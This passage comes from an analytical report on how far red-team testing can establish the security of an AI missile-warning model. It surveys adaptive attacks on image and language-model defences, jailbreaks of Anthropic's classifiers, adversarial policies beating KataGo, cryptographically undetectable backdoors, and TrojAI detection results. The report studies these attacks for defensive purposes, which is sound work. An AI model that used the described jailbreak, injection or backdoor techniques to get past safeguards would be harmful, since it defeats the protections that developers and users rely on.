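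The number of flaws matters most. If testers had removed all but one hard flaw, the rival would have a 73 per cent chance of finding it in 2,600 team-weeks. If that flaw were ten times harder to find, the chance would fall to 12 per cent. A small, carefully built system could therefore resist a long search, as Anderson suggested. But the owner could not tell from the red team's results alone that the system had reached this point, because a three-week test would almost certainly miss one hard flaw and also miss nearly all of 200.

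Some evidence suggests that flaws can become scarcer. Ozment found that people were discovering flaws at a decreasing rate in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. This is encouraging, but the rate would also fall if the easy flaws had run out and many hard ones remained.

Similar search methods would help the owner little unless the red team's effort were comparable to the rival's. Suppose both find flaws in exactly the same order, so that every flaw the team repairs is one the rival would have found. After a three-week test, the rival would still find about 197 flaws because it goes so much further down the list. If both sides spent 2,600 team-weeks and followed the same order, the rival would find none, compared with 40 if they searched independently.

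The rival gains much more from methods the testers lack. Suppose it has a technique that makes 20 of the 200 hard flaws easy to find for its own teams but not for the testers. A year of testing would remove almost none of the 20, and the rival would find the first within a day. The rival could therefore benefit from waiting for better tools, and AI-driven search makes this possibility more pressing.

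The model also treats flaws as separate faults that engineers can repair one at a time. That is reasonable for ordinary software, including the programs that carry data to and from a warning model, but less so for adversarial inputs. A warning model may misclassify a huge number of slightly different images, and training it to classify one correctly may not fix the others. The number of flaws a red team has repaired would then be a poor guide to how many remain.

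### The rising cost of each new flaw

The longer a search runs, the fewer flaws it finds per week, which limits what a rival gains from ten years of searching. Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), cites earlier work showing that testing a large system quickly reaches diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing* (2020), measured how steep the decline can be.

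Fuzzing tests a program automatically by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then calculated how soon each discovery would have come with more machines by dividing the time it took by the number of machines. The calculation assumed that the machines could share their progress instantly, so in practice it would take more machines to reach the same speed.

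Each additional flaw required multiplying the effort. If doubling the number of machines produced one more flaw, for example, finding another would mean doubling the number again. Finding the same flaws faster took much less extra effort. With 512 machines instead of one, a fuzzer could repeat almost six hours of discoveries in under a minute.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the effect with Google. Suppose Google finds no new bugs in a month with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google used, should find at most five more in a month. A defender who has searched at very large scale can therefore make the same method extremely expensive for anyone else.

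Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with the same kind of probability model as the one above. The number of discoveries rises this slowly when a few flaws are very easy to find, a great many are extremely rare, and the rest are spread between them. The pattern does not hold if all flaws are equally hard to find or if only one exists. A patient rival does better against the invented system with 270 flaws than under Böhme and Falk's pattern, because 200 of those flaws come within reach at about the same level of effort.

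A second invented example follows their pattern more closely. Suppose each doubling of total effort reveals four new flaws. After a three-week test by the owner, a rival that spends 2,600 team-weeks doubles the total effort almost ten times and finds about 39 flaws. The rival finds about 23 if the owner first tests for 52 team-weeks, and four if the owner tests for 2,600. To bring the rival's expected total below one, the owner needs about 13,700 team-weeks, more than five times the rival's effort.

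Accounting for the steep effort needed to find more flaws cuts the estimate from 197 to 39, which is still far more than the rival needs. This reduction also applies only while the rival keeps using the same method. Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's results pointed out that a better fuzzer can reduce the effort of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agreed that people who stop finding flaws should improve their tools instead of just adding machines. A rival can also improve its tools.

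### Estimating what remains from two teams' findings

The fish-counting formula estimates the total number of flaws as *ab*/*m*, where two independent red teams find *a* and *b* flaws and *m* appear on both lists. It underestimates the total when some flaws are harder to find than others. In the system with 270 flaws, two teams testing for three team-weeks each should find about 19 flaws apiece, with about 12 in common. The formula would estimate a total of 29. The teams would have found 25 different flaws between them, so the owner would conclude that three or four remain, when the true number is about 245.

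The estimate is so low because all 12 shared findings are easy flaws. Each team has a 78 per cent chance of finding any given easy flaw, so both teams find most of them. Each team's chance of finding a given hard flaw is about 0.15 per cent, and the chance that both find it is roughly two in a million. Hard flaws almost never appear on either list, so the overlap gives no information about how many exist.

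The same problem affects any mixture of easy and hard flaws. If *p* is each team's chance of finding a given flaw, then *a* and *b* are each about the sum of the *p* values, and *m* is about the sum of the *p*² values. The estimate is therefore about (Σ*p*)²/Σ*p*², which equals the true number of flaws when every *p* is the same and is smaller whenever they differ.

Longer tests improve the estimate slowly. The teams would estimate a total of about 80 flaws after 52 team-weeks each, and 264 after 2,600 each. The second estimate is close to the true total, but by then the teams would have searched for as long as the rival. The method works well only for flaws that both teams had a reasonable chance of finding.

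Teams that share information, training or tools will have an even larger overlap, which lowers the estimate further. If the teams have different specialities, such as radio links and office networks, they may share few findings even when together they have found nearly everything, and the formula will give too high a total. An owner who knows that the teams use similar methods can treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

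It is hard to interpret a small overlap between the flaws found by a private group and those found by the public. Ablon and Bogart suggested that the small overlap in their data could mean that flaws are plentiful, that they are very hard to find, or both. A rival would have many chances to find a flaw if flaws were plentiful, but might find none if they were few and well hidden. Herr and colleagues thought that rediscovery data might eventually improve estimates of how many flaws a program contains.

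Other methods of estimating undiscovered flaws do not need two teams. In *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments*, Llansó and McNeil combined data from several sources to estimate what proportion of a system's flaws remain undiscovered. An estimate based on other software can warn an owner that a short list of findings is probably incomplete, but it depends on how closely that software resembles the owner's system, and a classified warning system may have few good comparisons.

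An owner could learn more from two teams by recording when each team found each flaw and how much work it took. If both teams found the same flaws in the first few days and different flaws after that, the early overlap would be weak evidence about the later findings. The owner could then calculate a separate estimate for the flaws that took longest to find, but it would rest on very few shared findings, or none.

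## Machine-learning systems that passed their tests and failed against later attackers

A machine-learning model can misread so many slightly different inputs that researchers who test one seldom count its flaws. Instead, they run many attacks and report the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Readers can mistake a rate close to zero for a limit on what any attacker could do.

Later attackers have defeated a program that plays the board game Go, the safeguards on a commercial chatbot, and published defences of image and language models, all of which had passed earlier tests. None of these systems detects missiles, but they are useful here because researchers have published what access the attackers had and how much effort they spent. Nothing comparable is public for a warning model.

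### How a defence can pass its authors' tests

Designers usually test a defence with existing attacks. A real attacker can study the defence first and build an attack to beat it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

Image classifiers show why the two kinds of test can give opposite results. A common attack calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would shift the model's answer, changes every pixel a little in the most damaging direction, and repeats. If a defence rounds off the pixel values, most tiny changes no longer affect the answer, so the calculation gives the attack no direction to follow. The standard attack then succeeds less often, but the images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate the direction in another way and find them.

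Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described this weakness in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine recent defences, found that seven relied on hiding the slope, and broke six of those completely and one in part. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. Designers may give up sooner than an outsider would because they hope the attacks will fail.

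One approach, adversarial training, held up better. In this method, engineers generate new attacks against a model while it is still learning and teach it to resist them. This protected image models, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give help it should refuse. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user.

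The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, built automated attackers that try an input, observe the defended model's response and use it to improve the next attempt. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, a description of the defence or access to a filter's confidence scores.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
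|---|---|---|
| Adds protective wording to the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Uses a second model as a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Relies on a secret the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | All cases for Data Sentinel; 76–95% for MELON |

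Attacks had succeeded far less often in earlier tests. A fixed set of known attacks had worked against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 per cent of the time, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for attacks on it. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these percentages cannot be used to rank them reliably.

The result for MELON suggests that keeping a defence's design secret helps but does not stop most attacks. An attacker that knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one with full knowledge of it.

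Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges, although the organisers did not tell them which defences were in use. On a selection of tasks that both attempted, people succeeded on all of them and automated search on 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because a success by any one of them counted for the whole group.

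Simple algorithms break the defences of image classifiers far more reliably than people do, the reverse of the pattern with chatbots. This is probably because an algorithm can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, whereas changing one word can alter a sentence completely. A warning model that reads infrared images or radar measurements would resemble an image classifier more closely than a chatbot, so automated search might be a greater danger to it than attacks devised by people, provided that the attacker has the model or a good copy to practise on.

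Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best result an experiment can give a defence is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They did not try to measure the resources needed to beat each defence, but they suggested as a minimum standard that a defence should not count as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in about a day. A state could use far more computing power than that.

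### A Go program stronger than any human

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it can examine thousands of possible positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

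The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's internal values. In games it could only make legal moves.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. Its training took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version that did not search ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against ending games too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

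Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then captured the whole ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, this attacker won 95.7 per cent of its games against the repaired version and 97.3 per cent against the original. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when the original KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes a powerful home computer over an hour.

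The attacker lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by steering it into positions that a good opponent would have no reason to create. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. More games against strong players would have given better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength, but would probably not have revealed the ring attack. Similarly, a warning model's long record of correctly classifying rocket launches would probably not reveal how an attacker could fool it.

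For most of a losing game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture. If a warning model behaved the same way, an operator could not rely on a high confidence score as a sign that the input was genuine.

Training the ring attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's work by a V100, a processor widely used for machine learning. That was 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A red team with 106 V100s could have done the training in three weeks, which would fit within a short test. The team would also have needed the idea for the attack, working software and unlimited queries to KataGo. The GPU-day figure excludes the work Wang and colleagues did over a longer period to develop the method.

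One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the automated attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, used the same strategy to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The automated attacker also won 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but an ordinary amateur would expect to win no games. An attacker who cannot get access to a target may therefore learn something useful from a similar system.

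### Repairs to KataGo, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions that the ring attack had produced. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained attacker still used a form of the ring attack, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

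Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own method of training KataGo on examples of the attack. Between May and December 2023, the total amount of this training more than doubled, but a retrained attacker still won most games. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then lost a much larger group. An attacker trained to exploit it, using 6 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training, won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training data, but another version of the ring attacker beat the resulting program.

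For the second repair, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. The researchers then trained another attacker that had not been part of those rounds. It used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender and won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move.

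The third repair replaced the program's neural network with a different type, in case the old type was causing the weakness. The new program played at a professional level, but it also lost to ring attacks.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Same attacker, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
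| December 2023, with more such training | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with the newest attacks added | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Last attacker from the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |

Both kinds of training protected KataGo well against the attacks it had trained on. The successful new attacks mostly varied the ring's shape and size, and a human player who understood one could defend against the others just as easily. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings but not the general rule for when a ring is in danger. The nine successful repairs during the arms race were therefore poor evidence that the tenth attacker would fail.

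Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that, if anything, Go should be easier to defend than most tasks, because the program is far better than any human and the attacker can choose only from the legal moves. Missile warning differs from Go in ways that could make an attack harder or easier. A Go opponent can respond to KataGo's moves throughout a long game, while a rival might have only a few minutes of sensor data to manipulate. The Go attackers also practised against the real program, and the owner of a secret warning model would try to prevent that. But a rival faking sensor readings would be bound by far fewer rules than a Go player and would need to succeed only once, so even a win rate well below 42 per cent could be enough.

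### Anthropic's private test and public trial

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic uses to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping users with weapons. They are separate models that read the user's questions and the chatbot's answers. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

Testers of these filters look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly any forbidden question in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that testers found none in a private test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial that followed in February.

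| | Private test | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | Usually one retry after marking | Automated marking on request |
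| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the private test, participants could earn up to $15,000 for each report describing their methods. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When full detail was required, the most successful participant got six answers from all their methods combined. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

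That version of the filters was too strict for normal use, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary requests to Claude. Anthropic then changed the training data, the thresholds and the models used as filters. The improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude without filters. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Participants in the public trial were probably attacking the improved version, because both the trial and that version concentrated on chemical weapons.

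Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants passed them on the sixth and seventh days, and one of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

Chance alone could explain why the public trial found a universal jailbreak and the private test did not, even if the private test was sound and the more permissive filters were no weaker. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, a search of 4,720 hours that finds none shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/4,720, or one per 1,570 hours. The public trial's rate of one per 3,700 hours is well below that limit. At that rate, the private test would have had a 28 per cent chance of finding nothing (e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28).

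At the same discovery rate, a red team of five people working 40-hour weeks would put in 600 hours in three weeks and have a 15 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A rival with five people working for ten years would put in about 100,000 hours and should find about 27. Real discovery rates are not constant, since people learn and a company can change its filters. Still, even a private test as large as Anthropic's, which equals about two and a half years of work by one person, cannot rule out a rate at which a patient attacker would succeed many times.

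Anthropic pointed out that the public trial was easier than a real attack. Participants could have their answers marked at once, whereas a criminal would have to try a recipe to find out whether it worked. The company also left its filters unchanged during the trial, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update the filters. The owner of a warning model can also respond if it notices repeated probing, but not if the rival is probing a stolen copy.

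The private test also revealed a flaw outside the filters. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let a short piece of text through after a filter had flagged it. They did not count it against the classifiers, which was reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could still have used the error. Many of the best-scoring participants had also exploited weaknesses in the marking system, so some of the 4,720 hours tested the marking more than the filters.

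### Stronger filters and automated search

Anthropic kept testing and redesigning the filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions by how often paid testers found a high-risk flaw, meaning a method that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Methods that answered all eight questions |
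|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Version for general use | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The discovery times are the hours that successful testers reported spending. They leave out the time of everyone who failed, so they are much shorter than the total effort per discovery. The questions and rewards also changed from one version to the next.

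The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Its rate of high-risk flaws was about a quarter of the previous generation's, but this comparison rests on a single flaw found in 198,000 attempts. If the two versions had been equally weak, that many attempts should have produced about 3.7 such flaws, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been about 12 per cent. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain. The authors all worked for Anthropic, though they also reported results unfavourable to the company. They disclosed in a footnote that outside experts had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version with automated tools and substantial effort, after the paid testers had found none.

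In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* what they believed was the first fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Three months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* described testing the method on three later Claude models with 25 harmful biology questions. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the disguised questions got past the latest filter, and the models lost less than 5 per cent of their ability.

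One of the three models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also protected by the filter version that survived 1,736 hours of testing. Anthropic may have changed the filter between the two studies, so the same version may not have both passed and failed. Even so, the sequence illustrates how searching with one method can reveal little about what a new method will find. Most of the paid testers wrote their own attacks, so their hours without success did not measure resistance to an algorithm that nobody had yet published. The later result also reverses part of the result from October 2025, when people still outperformed automated search.

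### Whether testing made attacks more expensive

Defenders of such tests can reply that they were worthwhile even though the systems later failed, because each repair made the next attack harder. The best evidence for this comes from chatbot safeguards, where testers have recorded how many hours they spent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. A government red team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions on the first model, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including filters like Anthropic's, and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks.

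The fortyfold increase is large, but it describes one attack on each of two selected models, and the starting point was very low. It also applies mainly to biology, which companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A chatbot's general ability was a poor guide to its security, as KataGo's strength at Go had been. The institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

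The institute's red team also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Because a government team got these results in limited time, they set a low upper bound on *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack. They don't show how much longer a better safeguard might last.

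Testers at the research organisation FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two other leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each failed for less than $300. This shows that some safeguards make a known set of attacks far more expensive. However, $14,000 is where the unsuccessful search ended, so another method might cost less, and a nuclear-armed state could easily afford to spend much more.

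Anthropic's filters are the clearest example of testing that made a system harder to attack. Testers found two classes of attack on the previous generation, so the company redesigned the filter to read questions and answers together. The time that successful testers needed to find a universal jailbreak then rose from an average of 27 hours to 100, although the second figure comes from one person or team. The paid testers found none in the next two versions. This gain still holds against people working by hand, but the automated attacks of 2026 greatly reduce its value against a state, which could develop or copy such tools.

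The evidence that repeated retraining made KataGo harder to attack is mixed. After the first round of ring training, the attacker needed more computing power for each gain in win rate than it had against the original program, and the repaired versions resisted better when they examined many positions per move. With less search, the repairs do not seem to have increased the computing power needed for an attack. At 256 positions per move, the fresh attacker was winning over 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the first ring attacker had learned to beat the original program. It had a head start, though, because the researchers built it from an early, partly trained version of that attacker. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require a prohibitive amount of computing power, but the nine rounds did not achieve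 this.

The 12 language-model defences offer the least support for the defenders' reply. PIGuard and MELON blocked some attacks that succeeded elsewhere, and Nasr and colleagues thought filters were still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked against the prompt-based defences and the kinds that worked without them. They set out to break the defences, not to measure the resources an attacker needed, so their results cannot show whether any of the 12 increased those resources.

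## Backdoors planted in a model before it is tested

The people who beat KataGo and the chatbot filters had to search finished systems for weaknesses. A rival that can tamper with a warning model while engineers are still building it can instead plant a backdoor that only a secret trigger activates, and it can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to try.

### A 64-bit trigger

Accidental flaws often give testers clues that a planted backdoor need not leave. For example, a model that mistakes one sunlit cloud for a rocket plume will probably make the same mistake with similar clouds, so a tester who finds one error knows where to look for more.

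Suppose a backdoor activates only when 64 bits of the input, each a one or a zero, match a secret pattern. There are 2^64 possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. A red team that tried a billion patterns a second would need about 585 years to try them all. In three weeks it would try about one in 10,000 of them.

A government with 10,000 times as much computing power could finish in three weeks, but each extra bit in the pattern doubles the work. With 128 bits, the original team would need about 10^22 years.

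This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works and that the team can only try inputs. The search can be easier than that because many real backdoors also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, and a government team could read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

A backdoor also makes *C*, the minimum resources needed for a successful attack, depend on who is attacking. For the rival who planted it, *C* is what it takes to get the backdoor into the model and later present the trigger, but *C* could be far higher for everyone else. Thousands of hours of failed attacks by honest testers might therefore be good evidence about every adversary except the one that planted the backdoor.

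### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are as hard to find as certain codes are to break. In the simple version they begin with, the attacker divides the numbers in an input into *n* groups and adds a small circuit to the model. For each group, the circuit computes one bit, which records whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all *n* bits match the attacker's secret, the circuit overrides the model's answer.

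An input chosen without knowledge of the secret has a 2^−*n* chance of opening this backdoor. The attacker has to flip the sign of at most one number in each group, plus one more to select the answer. In a 64 by 64 image with *n* = 64, that means changing at most 65 of 4,096 pixels. If the engineers have centred the brightness values on zero, the attacker can choose pixels close to average brightness, so the changes can be tiny.

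Anyone who reads the model can find this secret, so the full version uses a digital signature instead. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The model contains only the public key. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid.

This method works on any model. Testers who can only send inputs and read the answers have no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Collecting triggered inputs does not help them make new ones. The proof, like most modern cryptography, depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

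Testers who can inspect the model may notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Their result for testers with this access is stronger but covers far fewer models, namely two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One of them, random Fourier features, multiplies the input by many random numbers, applies a cosine function to the results and learns only how much weight to give each output.

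The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. The numbers look ordinary but share a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to an input reverses the model's answer. In models that use random Fourier features, even inspectors with all the parameters and training data cannot feasibly tell the rigged model from a clean one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. But anyone who sees a single triggered input beside the original can work out the secret and reuse it. The proof for a second kind of neural network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph.

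The inspection result does not cover modern image classifiers, whose many layers all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting random numbers would survive training. Their proofs also describe how the difficulty of detecting a backdoor grows as the secret gets longer, so they do not establish how many years detection would take for a particular model.

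Physical sensors also make the attack harder. A rival can put a heat source in front of a satellite, but it cannot set individual pixels from the ground, and haze or sensor noise could spoil an exact pattern. Error-correcting codes could make the signature version of the backdoor tolerate some noise, though no public experiment appears to have tried this with a real infrared sensor. A rival that had broken into the data link could set the pixels directly.

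Later theoretical work has identified more kinds of models at risk. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applied the same definitions to language models and to networks whose workings an attacker has scrambled. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, again assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

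### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as washing removes germs that nobody can see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and illustrates the method with a program that adds numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. Because *u* cancels out, the answer should still be *x* + *y*, but the user never asks the original question, for which an attacker might have prepared a false answer.

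All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85^3). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The trick works because the answers to different sums are related in a known way. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks in which the correct answers closely follow a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes small decision trees. The task of telling a rocket plume from a sunlit cloud has no known structure of this kind.

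Another option is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This can neutralise a trigger that depends on changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that uses larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on real launches.

The owner can also discard the model and train a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as the trivial solution because they want a method that takes fewer resources than retraining. Retraining may be the best solution for a warning model that classifies images, because such a model usually takes far less computing power to train than a leading language model. But the new training run needs trustworthy data, software and random numbers. Retraining on the same poisoned data would probably restore the backdoor.

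### Detection in the TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find out how well software can detect backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. A test team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology generated 19,264 models, roughly half with backdoors. Research teams practised on some of the models and then submitted detection software, which the test team ran on models it had withheld, without the researchers present.

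The software could read every parameter. The most successful approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from an answer to find a pattern that forces the model to give it. The other main approach looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, but it was much less effective on large models.

The table gives the best score for trigger inversion in six of the rounds. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

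| Round | Models in the hidden test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are much better than the 585-year calculation would suggest, because reading the parameters gives testers far more information than guessing triggers. The image rounds are the closest to a test of a warning model that reads infrared images. The perfect score for language models is limited evidence because it comes from only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors and a detector caught all six, it could still miss up to 39 per cent of similar backdoors, at 95 per cent confidence.

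Detectors did worse when the backdoors changed. Those tuned for one round of image classifiers often performed poorly on models from another, although one team's later submissions generalised better. The test team also tried detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably than the programme had required. In a question-answering round, the typical score fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors that had previously scored a perfect 1.00 got very different scores on these models, and the worst did little better than guessing. A rival might accept an unreliable trigger if it could present the trigger many times during one missile's flight.

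Some clean models had accidentally learned false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors mistook these for backdoors. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut without planting anything.

How much the owner learns from a passed test depends on whether the rival designed its backdoor to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent and uses a detector that flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 0.6 per cent. Now suppose the rival has tuned its backdoor until the detector catches it only 10 per cent of the time. Backdoored and clean models then pass equally often, so the chance stays at 5 per cent after a pass.

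A rival could do much of this tuning on its own, because the programme published many of its practice models and the research teams published their methods. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the programme explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. Attacks have improved since then. *IU* (2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that largely withstood three common removal methods. The detectors tested in the paper could not find the backdoor when the attacker had poisoned only 0.16 per cent of the training data.

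Removing backdoors was still an unsolved problem when TrojAI ended. One team's method reduced the success rate of triggers in image classifiers to 7 per cent while keeping accuracy on ordinary images at 96 per cent or more. But the method learned from 288 example models, half of them with known backdoors, and an owner facing a new type of backdoor might have no such examples. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be sure a treated model is free of backdoors.

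They also report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had run TrojAI detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack. This is modest evidence that such attacks are rare in public models, but little evidence about a military model, which a rival would have more reason to target and which outsiders cannot check.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

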